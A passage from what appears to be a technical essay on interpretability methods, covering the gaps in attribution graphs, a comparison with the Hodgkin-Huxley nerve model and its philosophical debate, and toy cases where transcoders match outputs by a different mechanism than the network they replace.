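Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The network predicts "Sally". This is usually explained by an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current word and attends to the word after it. Here it matches the second "Aunt" with the first and copies "Sally". But the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku only shows "Sally" features activating "say Sally" features and raising the "Sally" logit. It does not show that the head attended to "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt". If someone changed the first "Aunt" to "Cousin", the head should attend less to "Sally", but a reader could not predict this from the graph.

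The same gap hides the most interesting step in how the network answers a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked it what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The network chose B. The main cause in the graph is a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but this doesn't explain how the network identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that seem to activate on the correct option, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They suspect that attention heads use these features to find the right answer, but say other explanations are possible.

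The replacement and completeness scores do not measure this gap, because each edge already includes the attention weight. A graph could score 1.0 on both and still not explain why any head attended where it did.

To explain attention, researchers would have to trace the score that a head gives each position before it converts the scores into weights. Apart from a scaling factor, the score for looking from position $t$ to position $j$ is

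$$s_{t,j} = (W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_j),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are fixed matrices. If $x_t$ and $x_j$ are sums of feature contributions $u_a$ and $v_b$, the score splits into one term for each pair:

$$s_{t,j} = \sum_a \sum_b (W_Q u_a)\cdot(W_K v_b).$$

For the induction example, an important pair would be "the current word is Aunt" at the end of the text and "the previous word was Aunt" at the position of "Sally". But 100 contributions at each position give 10,000 pairs for a single head. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that several heads may contribute to the same behavior, so examining each one alone could be misleading. The weights from each position also add up to one, so the weight on "Sally" depends on the scores of all the other words.

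Later work has begun to fill this gap. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues mention an extension of attribution graphs that includes attention computations, but nobody had reproduced it on open models when they wrote. Draye and colleagues cite work on attention attribution by Kamath and colleagues and plan to add a similar method to their software, but the 2026 version still freezes attention.

### Features that stay inactive

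A graph contains only active features, but sometimes a network behaves as it does because a feature is inactive. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that activate by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar people and facts suppress them.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from the default connection and −5 from features for the basketball player Michael Jordan. The total is −2, so the feature stays inactive, and the graph omits the feature and its two incoming edges. If the question is about the unknown "Michael Batkin", the −5 is missing and the total is +3, which activates the feature if its threshold is below 3. The graph for Jordan can show why the network favours "basketball", but not why it doesn't decline to answer.

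Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. This works when researchers already suspect which contrast matters. Otherwise, they would have to search tens of millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest testing which features would become active if one other feature were removed. Neither score counts suppressed features, because an inactive feature doesn't influence anything.

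### Pruned nodes and simplified diagrams

Pruning creates a less serious kind of gap, because researchers can restore a node they have removed. To this extent a pruned graph resembles a mechanism schema, whereas nobody can yet replace an error node with the computation behind it. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report how completeness falls as they prune more heavily:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
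|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Such scores depend on how researchers count the removed nodes as errors. When Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues calculate replacement scores, they add the effect of each removed feature to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. If two features removed from the same layer and position affect a later node by +3 and −3, their effects cancel and the score shows no loss.

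Published diagrams usually simplify the pruned graph further, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these simplified versions. The diagrams leave out parts that the team considers necessary but "boring", such as features indicating that a prompt is about mathematics. Such parts can make up much of the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared a graph for the Dallas prompt with one for the same question about Oakland. About half of the total influence in each graph ran through features that had the same role in both, such as responding to prepositions.

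The contrast to be explained determines whether omitting these shared features from a diagram matters, but a reader who sees only the diagram has no score for how much is missing.

### Labels as filler terms

Feature and supernode labels can hide gaps even when the graph has no errors. "Say during", for example, looks like a single step. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so the label did not describe when any one feature would activate. They also found that features become more specific as the CLT grows. A larger CLT may therefore reduce the errors that the scores measure but leave researchers more features to group and label by hand, a step the scores do not cover.

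For addition, researchers can replace a vague feature label with an exact description. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. From ordinary text examples, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but if the first were correct, the feature would also activate for 32 + 63.

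No comparable list of cases exists for labels such as "harmful request" or "unknown entity". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that broad labels like these combine features with different, more specialised roles. Such a label can be a useful provisional name, but it becomes a harmful filler term if readers take it as a full description of what the features do.

Automated labelling makes labels more consistent, but they can still be vague or wrong. In the Dallas and Oakland graphs, the automated method put 29 shared features into differently named supernodes. Most of the changes made sense, such as "Say (Austin)" becoming "Say (Sacramento)", and only four were real inconsistencies.

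### Which gaps researchers can measure

| Gap | Marked in the graph? | Counted by the scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction errors | Yes, if it has error nodes | Yes |
| Pruned nodes | Usually not | Yes, if researchers treat them as errors |
| Parts omitted from simplified diagrams | No | No |
| Causes of attention patterns | No | No |
| Suppressed features | No | No |
| Vague or wrong labels | No | No |

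The scores cover only the first two gaps, so a high score means that little influence comes from errors, but the explanation may still be far from complete. The unmarked gaps are more likely to mislead because readers have no reason to look for them.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that this is hard to quantify, that their published examples are success cases, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the network's mechanisms. This subjective estimate is the closest thing to an overall measure of how often the method works, but it covers only one network and one team's choice of prompts. It still suggests that published graphs make the method seem to work more often than it does.

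In one case study, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance, and found features for the planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the network may not have planned, or the CLT may have lacked the relevant features. Because the CLT can miss features, they say that a search for dangerous mechanisms that found nothing would be only very modest evidence that a network is safe.

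## The Hodgkin-Huxley model as a precedent

Long before anyone trained a transcoder, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, published closely fitted equations that reproduce the nerve impulse in considerable detail, although nobody then knew the composition of the membrane that produces it. Philosophers still disagree about whether the equations explain the impulse. Biologists have since studied the membrane closely, so we can check which parts of the model matched the mechanism.

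### The voltage clamp

A nerve cell sends signals along a thin fibre called an axon. At rest, the inside of the axon is electrically negative compared with the outside. During a nerve impulse, or action potential, the voltage across the axon's membrane rises sharply and falls back within a few milliseconds. Sodium ions flowing into the axon cause the rise, and potassium ions flowing out cause the fall.

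A nerve impulse is hard to study because it involves a feedback loop. The voltage across the membrane affects how easily ions cross it, and the ions that cross change the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley interrupted this loop with a voltage clamp, a device that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and records the current required to keep it there. They used the squid's giant axon, which is wide enough to hold a long electrode.

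A depolarisation makes the inside of the axon less negative. After a sudden depolarisation, the membrane's sodium conductance (how easily sodium crosses it) rises quickly and then falls, even if the voltage stays the same. The potassium conductance rises more slowly and stays high. In experiments with little sodium outside the axon, the sodium current reversed direction but followed the same time course, so the conductance seemed to depend on the voltage and not on the current.

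### The equations

The model adds up four currents:

$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + \bar g_K n^4 (V-V_K) + \bar g_{Na} m^3 h\,(V-V_{Na}) + \bar g_l (V-V_l).$$

Here $V$ is the membrane's departure from its resting voltage, and in the 1952 paper a depolarisation makes it negative. The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The other three are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak current carried by other ions. Each is a conductance multiplied by a driving force, which is zero at the voltage where there is no net flow of those ions. The constants $\bar g_K$ and $\bar g_{Na}$ are maximum conductances, and $n$, $m$ and $h$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each maximum is available.

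All three numbers change according to the same kind of equation. For $n$ it is

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \alpha_n(1-n) - \beta_n n,$$

where the rates $\alpha_n$ and $\beta_n$ depend only on the voltage.

The fourth power accounts for the delay with which the measured potassium conductance rises after a depolarisation, and for its immediate fall when the voltage returns to rest. If $n$ rises from 0 towards 1, it reaches 0.39 after half of its time constant, but $n^4$ reaches only 0.02. If $n$ instead falls from 1 towards 0, $n^4$ drops to 0.14 in the same time. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the initial delay better, but Hodgkin and Huxley did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

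The equation for sodium conductance needs a term that makes the conductance fall again after it rises. As $m$ rises, the $m^3$ term makes the conductance increase after a short delay, and the slower fall of $h$ then shuts off the current, a process called inactivation. Hodgkin and Huxley could have used a single variable with a more complicated equation, but they chose two because these were simpler to apply to their results.

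They fitted the rates in two stages. First, for each clamped voltage, they chose the time constant that best matched the recorded curve. For a depolarisation of 63 millivolts (mV), the potassium conductance levelled off at 15.3 units, and they took the maximum to be 24.3. The final value of $n$ was therefore $(15.3/24.3)^{1/4} \approx 0.89$. The best time constant was 1.7 milliseconds, which gives

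$$\alpha_n = \frac{0.89}{1.7} \approx 0.52, \qquad \beta_n = \frac{1-0.89}{1.7} \approx 0.06 \quad\text{per millisecond}.$$

In the second stage, they plotted the rates from several axons against voltage and found formulas for smooth curves through the points:

$$\alpha_n = \frac{0.01\,(V+10)}{e^{(V+10)/10}-1}, \qquad \beta_n = 0.125\,e^{V/80}.$$

At $V = -63$, the formulas give $\alpha_n = 0.53$ and $\beta_n = 0.06$. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the formula for $\alpha_n$ partly because it was among the simplest that fitted, and partly because it resembled an existing equation for a charged particle in an electric field. They attached little weight to the formula for $\beta_n$.

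They also offered a physical picture in which potassium can cross the membrane only where four particles have all moved into position. If each particle is in position with probability $n$, independently of the others, all four are in position with probability $n^4$. Similarly, $m^3h$ is the probability that three activating particles are in position and a blocking particle is not.

### Predicting the impulse

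Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the whole model to recordings made at clamped voltages. They then let the model's voltage vary freely and calculated the shape of an impulse. To calculate an impulse travelling along the axon, they had to guess its speed. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage went towards plus or minus infinity, so they adjusted the guess until the voltage returned to its resting value.

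This gave a constant $K$ of 10.47 per millisecond, from which they could calculate the speed for a particular axon. The axon they used for comparison had a radius $a$ of 0.0238 cm, an internal resistivity $R_2$ of 35.4 ohm-cm and a membrane capacity $C_M$ of one microfarad per square centimetre:

$$\theta = \sqrt{\frac{K a}{2R_2 C_M}} = \sqrt{\frac{10{,}470 \times 0.0238}{2 \times 35.4 \times 10^{-6}}} \approx 1{,}880\ \text{cm/s}.$$

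The predicted speed was 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed in the same axon was 21.2, so the prediction was about 11% too low. Predicting the speed was a much harder test than matching the clamp data, because Hodgkin and Huxley had not adjusted any constant to fit an impulse. The model also predicted the short period after an impulse when the axon cannot fire again, and the impulse that sometimes occurs when an inward current stops.

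The calculated impulses still had peaks that were too sharp. Hodgkin and Huxley traced this to the potassium conductance, which rose too early because the fourth power of $n$ gave too little delay. They could check this diagnosis within the model. If the inside of the axon is more negative than usual beforehand, $n$ starts lower and the delay is longer, and the calculated peak was rounder under those conditions. The calculated exchange of potassium ions during each impulse was also too large, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

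### What Hodgkin and Huxley claimed

Despite these successes, Hodgkin and Huxley warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind when writing them. They thought that equations of a very different form could probably have described the clamp data just as well and that their picture of moving particles was unlikely to be correct.

Hodgkin and Huxley had already seen one plausible mechanism fail. They began their experiments with the idea that a negatively charged carrier molecule takes each sodium ion across the membrane. This agreed reasonably well with the sodium current measured 0.2 milliseconds after a depolarisation at different voltages. But the carriers would have to move before they could release any sodium inside the cell, so a large outward current should come before the inward one. The experiments showed no sign of this outward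 current.

But in the paragraph after their warning, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that they considered it established that permeability changes of the kind they had measured were "a sufficient explanation" of the impulse and the other phenomena they had reproduced. They regarded the cause of those changes as still unknown.

### Does the model explain the impulse?

Craver emphasises the warning and compares the equations to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicts the positions of planets without describing what moves them. On this view, the equations for $n$, $m$ and $h$ are phenomenological, and the particles are at most a how-possibly sketch. Craver grants that Hodgkin and Huxley knew more than their equations state, including which ions cross the membrane, and that this knowledge gave a partial explanation. *Why the Hodgkin and Huxley Model Does Not Explain the Action Potential* adds that neuroscientists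 lacked crucial details until they could describe the molecular mechanism.

Craver also argues that an equation does not specify what causes what. The formula relating a pendulum's length to its period can be solved for either quantity, but only the length is a cause. This is true, but the clamp experiments supply much of the missing causal information, because Hodgkin and Huxley set the voltage themselves and watched the conductance respond.

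Bogen (2006), in *The Hodgkin-Huxley Equations and the Concrete Model*, holds that much of the equations' importance lies in helping researchers apply results from squid axons to other neurons. Bogen later described the equations not just as incomplete but as "neither true nor false". Pence (2017) replies in *Potential Controversies* that the equations imply something false about sodium inactivation, which would be impossible if they had no factual content. Pence also holds that Hodgkin and Huxley were estimating quantities in an already proposed causal structure, rather than fitting an arbitrary curve.

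This reply works against Bogen's stronger claim but less well against Craver, because an equation can express a causal claim without evidence to support it. Pence reads the warning as a narrow remark about the choice between one complicated variable and two simple ones, but Hodgkin and Huxley's wording is broader. They say their success does not support the mechanism they had in mind.

Marcel Weber attributes the model's explanatory power to the physical laws it uses. By Ohm's law, each current equals a conductance times a driving force. The Nernst equation gives the voltage at which an ion's net flow stops. At room temperature, this voltage is about 25 mV times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the ion's concentrations on the two sides of the membrane, or 58 mV for a tenfold difference. Weber accepts that Hodgkin and Huxley obtained the conductance formulas by fitting curves, but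 argues that the model has explanatory value despite this and their false assumptions about the mechanism. The model is also modular, so a researcher can change the sodium driving force, for example, without changing the potassium term.

Schaffner (2006), in *Theories, Models, and Equations in Biology*, emphasizes the Hodgkin-Huxley model's role as a prototype more than universal laws. Biologists extend the model by analogy to other organisms, and its simplified equations unify findings at several levels.

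The laws explain how currents follow from conductances, but the shape of an impulse also depends on when the conductances change. No law in the model determines that timing, so Craver's objection has force here. The laws also did not hold exactly. Hodgkin and Huxley found that the potassium concentration outside the axon had less effect on the voltage at which the potassium current is zero than the Nernst equation predicts, and they suspected that this was connected to the error they could not explain.

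Levy's *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* gives the most developed defence of the model. Levy distinguishes a sketch, which omits details because nobody knows them, from an abstraction, which omits them because they are unnecessary for the question at hand. The question here is how events in single molecules add up to the behaviour of a whole cell. Answering it only requires assuming that the membrane contains many separate gates, that each is either open or closed, and that each responds to the voltage independently of the others.

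Such gates produce a smooth current when there are many of them. If each gate is open half the time, about 50 of 100 gates will be open at any moment, give or take 5, so the current fluctuates by 10%. With a million gates, about 500,000 will be open, give or take 500, and the current fluctuates by only 0.1%. This calculation doesn't depend on the gates' structure.

Levy argues that Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for separate gates. Temperature strongly affected how fast the conductance rose but had little effect on its maximum, as one would expect if warmth makes gates move faster without adding new ones. Levy also cites the failure of the carrier idea, but this evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the 1952 paper rejected only a detailed version and left the general idea open.

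Critics reply that Hodgkin and Huxley wanted more than this. Pence points out that Huxley, in his Nobel lecture, described the equations as a first approximation to the actual molecular mechanism. Singam and Saraswat, in *Is the Hodgkin-Huxley Model an Incomplete Explanation of the Action Potential?*, argue that only mechanistic details, not abstract features, allow researchers to control particular impulses. This seems too strong, because the model predicts the effect of changing the temperature or the sodium concentration, and both are ways of controlling an impulse. But researchers could not have used the model to work out which drug would block a sodium gate.

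Much of the dispute depends on which phenomenon is to be explained, as Pence suggests. The model accounts well for the rise and fall of the voltage in terms of two conductances with different timing. It also describes how depolarisation raises the sodium conductance, but doesn't explain why. Levy and Craver largely agree on both points, but they disagree about whether the account of the voltage was already a satisfactory explanation in 1952.

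### What researchers found in the membrane

The word "channel" began as a filler term. Craver quotes the biophysicist Bertil Hille, who recalled that from 1965 to 1973, prominent scientists at Biophysical Society meetings routinely asked anyone who used the word to declare that it had no mechanistic implications. These declarations made it clear that the mechanism was still unknown. Researchers eventually isolated the channels, which are proteins, and worked out much of how they open and close.

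| In the 1952 model | Later findings |
|---|---|
| Sodium and potassium conductances change separately | The two ions have separate channels |
| Conductances change smoothly | Single channels switch between open and closed at random, and their sum is smooth |
| Some charged component of the membrane moves | Researchers recorded a small current from this movement |
| $n^4$ suggests four particles that move across the membrane | The potassium channel has four subunits, which change shape instead |
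| $m^3$ suggests three activating particles | The sodium channel has four subunits |
| $h$ depends only on voltage | Inactivation depends largely on activation |

Recordings from single channels are the best evidence for Levy's reading. Sigworth and Neher published recordings from individual sodium channels in 1980, and the sum of several hundred of them resembled the current of a whole cell. As Levy stresses, these recordings confirmed the picture of separate gates before anyone knew much about the channels' structure.

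Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because it was simple enough, although a fifth or sixth would probably have fitted the data better. The exponent matches the potassium channel's four subunits, but if they had considered only fit, they would have inferred five or six particles and been further from the truth. Craver calls such correspondences fortuitous. That may be slightly too strong, since the delay in the data does suggest several steps before a channel opens, but the fit could not establish how many.

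The model's most instructive error concerns sodium inactivation. In the model, $h$ responds directly to voltage, independently of $m$. Pence reports that a distinct part of the channel does cause inactivation, as the model suggests, but that this part does not respond to voltage as the model implies. In later accounts, inactivation depends on activation. The voltage first activates the channel, and the blocking part can then move into place.

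A simplified case shows how this could go unnoticed in the clamp data. Suppose a channel has to open before it can inactivate, and inactivation then takes 0.5 milliseconds on average at any voltage. If a weak depolarisation opens channels after 5 milliseconds on average, they inactivate after 5.5, and if a strong one opens them after 0.2, they inactivate after 0.7. Inactivation seems to speed up with voltage, although only opening does, and a formula in which $h$ depends on voltage can fit the result. If something prevented the channels from opening, none would inactivate in this simplified case, whereas the 1952 equations predict that $h$ would still fall.

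In terms of the 3M requirement, the model had a variable for each process but was wrong about a dependency between them. But it correctly treated inactivation as a separate process. In 1973, Armstrong, Bezanilla and Rojas used enzymes inside the axon to remove inactivation and leave the rest of the sodium conductance in place.

### Comparison with transcoders

Researchers train a transcoder in much the same way that Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their conductances. The voltage clamp gave each part of the model a controlled input, free from errors in the other parts. Similarly, transcoders learn from the original network's activations. In both cases, the errors interact only when researchers assemble the parts. In the Hodgkin-Huxley model, for example, the early rise in potassium conductance distorts the calculated impulse.

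Testing the assembled model is therefore more informative. Hodgkin and Huxley's predicted speed could have been badly wrong, so its near agreement with the measured speed is evidence for their model. The corresponding test for a transcoder is to run the unassisted replacement model, such as the 18-layer one that matched its original on about half of the selected tokens. Hodgkin and Huxley could have matched one impulse perfectly by recording the difference between the real and calculated currents and adding it to their equation. A local replacement model matches one prompt in the same way.

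Researchers also chose the form of both kinds of model partly for convenience. The clamp data did not require a fourth power or two separate sodium variables, and an MLP's inputs and outputs do not require a description in which only a few features are active at a time. Researchers impose sparsity because they want features they can read. The potassium exponent shows why they should not choose between such forms by fit alone, since a model with lower reconstruction error may describe the parts less accurately.

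The 1952 model has only about twenty fitted or measured constants, so it had little freedom to match the voltage-clamp data without capturing something general about the membrane. A transcoder with millions of features has far more freedom, so a close fit is weaker evidence that it has captured something general about the network.

Levy's defence is also difficult to apply to neural networks. It works because a membrane contains huge numbers of similar channels that act independently, so their individual details average out. The neurons in an MLP layer have different weights, and those differences let the layer treat Texas and California differently. A researcher who omits the details of individual neurons needs another reason to think they don't matter. *Model reduction as interpretability* may offer a closer precedent from neuroscience, since it starts from simulated neurons with known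 parts and searches for a simpler description.

The comparison fails most clearly on access to the mechanism. Hodgkin and Huxley didn't know the membrane's thickness or composition, and they couldn't identify its molecules from their electrical recordings. But interpretability researchers can read every weight in the network they study.

This access also saves time. The enzyme experiment that separated inactivation from activation came twenty-one years after the Hodgkin-Huxley model was published, but a comparable experiment on a neural network takes a few lines of code.

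## Replacements that reach the same output by a different mechanism

Nobody knows the full mechanism of a large language model, so researchers cannot compare a transcoder's mechanism with it directly. They can do so for small networks they designed, or for layers whose units they already know. In several such cases, the replacement reproduced the outputs almost perfectly but computed them differently.

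### A transcoder that memorises

Olah started with a layer that computes absolute values. It needs two ReLU units for each input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

For $x_i = -0.4$, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Each output depends only on its own input. In the training data, each input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1, and the transcoder learned almost exactly these units.

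Olah then made one data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear over and over. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds

$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On the repeated point, $p\cdot x = 3$, so the feature has an activation of 1 and outputs exactly $p$. If only two of the first three inputs are positive, $p\cdot x$ is at most 2 and the feature stays inactive. The transcoder still had features for the three separate inputs, but they had shifted so that they no longer activated on $p$.

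The original layer has no unit for $p$. The transcoder learned one because the sparsity penalty favours memorisation, which needs only one active feature on $p$, while the original mechanism needs three. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that memorisation depended on their product.

Olah measured memorisation by taking the length of a feature's output in the direction of $p$ and subtracting the largest of that output's first three coordinates, with negative results counted as zero. The extra feature outputs (1, 1, 1), so it scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. A feature that outputs (1, 0, 0) scores zero, because 0.58 − 1 is negative.

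The memorised feature gives the right output on $p$ but responds wrongly to changes. If the third input falls from 1 to 0.8, the original layer outputs (1, 1, 0.8). In the example above, the memorised feature's activation falls to 0.8, so the transcoder outputs (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) unless another feature becomes active. A researcher who studied the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the layer's first two outputs depend on the third input.

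Both networks and transcoders memorise data. If a network has memorised some data, its transcoder should have a feature for that data. But a researcher cannot tell from the feature alone whether the network or the transcoder did the memorising.

### Jacobian matching

The two mechanisms differ in their Jacobians. For the first three inputs and outputs, these tables of derivatives at $p$ are

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorised}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

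Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\rVert_F^2.$$

Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Full Jacobians would be extremely expensive to compute for a large layer. Olah therefore multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and compares the results, which on average gives the same penalty apart from a constant $K$:

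$$\mathbb{E}_v\; K\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\,v\rVert_2^2.$$

Comparing the weights directly would not work as well, because different weights can describe the same mechanism. For example, reordering a layer's neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights, doesn't change what the layer does or its Jacobian.

With Jacobian matching, the memorisation feature disappeared from the toy model, but the features for the three separate inputs were still slightly off. Olah presents this result as preliminary and describes two problems with the method.

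Gradient masking, a problem already known from work on adversarial attacks, is one way a transcoder can match the Jacobian without using the right mechanism. The transcoder can learn features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to an ordinary L1 penalty, but they strongly affect the Jacobian. The tanh penalty reduces this problem because it comes closer to counting active features.

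The other problem is superposition. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, its Jacobian will contain one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the rest. Olah regards the small components as side effects that a transcoder should not copy, so the transcoder's Jacobian should not match the network's exactly, but nobody has a rule for how close it should be.

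Sparsity also limits how well a transcoder can match the original Jacobian. Each active feature contributes one input direction and one output direction to it, so a transcoder with one active feature cannot reproduce the three independent connections at $p$. Doing so requires at least three active features, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, try to avoid this conflict with a different kind of replacement:

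$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x.$$

The function $\phi$ determines whether transform $t$ is active. When it is active, the matrices $U_t$ and $V_t$ apply a linear transformation to the whole input, so a single active unit can carry many independent connections. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues developed the method partly because transcoders had broken addition into lookup features such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". Other research suggests that networks arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do the arithmetic. In that case, the lookup features give correct sums but don't capture the structure the network uses to compute them.

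In an 18-layer model, the new replacements matched the original Jacobians better than transcoders did, and larger transcoders seemed to match them less well than smaller ones. But the transforms are harder to interpret than transcoder features because they have no fixed output direction.

### Layers with known neurons

The absolute-value layer is extremely simple, and Olah chose the repeated point to cause problems. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested transcoders on a small language model they had trained on children's stories. Each of the model's MLP layers has 8,192 neurons but uses only the eight most active for each token, so the layer already has the sparse form a transcoder is meant to find.

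A transcoder for one layer had as many features as the layer had neurons and the same limit of eight active at once, so it could have copied the layer exactly. Its normalised error was only 0.01. But the average cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the closest one in the transcoder was 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

This average weights all neurons equally, including the about 3.5% that hardly ever activate, so the transcoder may have copied the most important neurons more closely than the average suggests. A sparse autoencoder did worse, with a similarity of 0.465. The transcoder's result still shows that a transcoder can have a very low error without recovering the layer's own units, even when it could copy them exactly.

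Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar when they trained new MLPs to imitate a 10,240-neuron MLP from Gemma 3 4B. An imitation of the same size had close matches for 72.6% of the original neurons. An imitation one-eighth that size could have copied 12.5% of the original neurons but matched only 0.9%, yet it still reproduced about 85% of the variation in the output.

One neuron in the original layer activates on opening brackets in asides. A smaller imitation of the layer had no close match for this neuron, but the imitation's neurons for dashes, commas and digits together produced much of the same effect.

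### Two steps turned into one

In these examples, a replacement layer differs from the original within a single step. A cross-layer transcoder can also merge several steps into one. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show this with a network that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b)\ \text{AND}\ (c \text{ XOR } d).$$

XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

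$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer has one neuron, which combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

Lange and colleagues then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the features correspond to the four input combinations that make the expression true. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding outputs.

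Take the input $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$, $d=1$, for which the expression is true:

| Stage | Original network | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the first layer | $e = 1$ and $h = 1$ | One feature for this combination of inputs |
| Output of the first layer | $e = 1$, $h = 1$ | The feature's first decoder writes $e = 1$, $h = 1$ |
| Active in the second layer | $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(1+0+0+1-1) = 1$ | Nothing |
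| Output of the second layer | $i = 1$ | The same feature's second decoder writes $i = 1$ |

In the original network, $i$ depends on $e$ and $h$. In the CLT, all three depend directly on the inputs, and $i$ does not depend on $e$ or $h$. The CLT represents every variable correctly but gets a dependency wrong, so it fails the second clause of the 3M requirement.

Setting $e$ to 0 after the first layer shows the difference. The original network then computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(0+0+0+1-1) = 0$, so its answer changes to false. The CLT still gives $i = 1$, because it has already determined the second layer's output from the inputs. Per-layer transcoders for the same network also had perfect reconstruction, but their second-layer features took input only from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the original neuron does.

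Olah expected that requiring a replacement to match every layer would limit how far its mechanism can diverge from the original model's. This requirement constrains a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) less, because a CLT can use a single nonlinear step to predict the output of several layers.

A single cross-layer feature can describe several layers well when they add to the same feature in turn, much as if they were one large MLP. Lange and colleagues object to this only when a later layer turns an earlier layer's result into something new. In the Boolean network, $e$ and $h$ occupy different directions from $i$, so the second layer does more than strengthen an existing signal.

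### Why the shortcut costs so little

The CLT's training loss favors accurate reconstruction and few active features, and neither requires the CLT to keep the original model's steps. The usual sparsity penalty applies tanh to the product of $c$, a feature's activation, and the length of its concatenated decoder vector. This length grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. For example, concatenating sixteen decoder vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length only $\sqrt{16} = 4$.

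Suppose that $c$, the activation and the length of each decoder vector are all 1. The shortcut then costs much less than the two-step solution:

| Solution | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One feature that writes to two layers | $\tanh(\sqrt 2) \approx 0.89$ |
| One feature in each of two layers | $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$ |

In CLTs that fix the number of active features, such as the one by Zhuo and colleagues, extra decoders do not increase the sparsity penalty.

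The shortcut uses a lookup table with a separate entry for every combination of inputs. Even a large table incurs only a small penalty if one entry is active at a time, because the penalty depends on how many features are active at once. The size of the CLT does limit how large the table can be. A table for 16 inputs fits easily, but a table for every possible sentence would not, so a CLT for a language model probably has to keep more of the intermediate steps.

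Lange and colleagues propose several changes, which they had not yet tested systematically:

- **Separate norms:** add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that sixteen of length 1 count as 16 instead of 4.
- **Shorter reach:** let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer network, a reach of five layers would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. But a feature could still skip steps within its reach.
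- **Balanced activity:** penalise large differences between layers in the number of active features. This could create spurious features in layers that really do little.
- **Matching neurons:** reward features whose activations correlate with those of the original neurons in each layer.

They consider separate norms the most promising change in the short term. However, the change may not help much if the sum stays inside the tanh function. In the example above, the shortcut's penalty would rise from 0.89 to $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$, still well below the other solution's 1.52, because tanh never exceeds 1. In an informal trial with CLTs for Qwen 3, separate norms made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers. Applying tanh to each decoder vector separately would remove the shortcut's advantage in this example, since both solutions would have a penalty of 1.52.

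### Signs of collapse in language models

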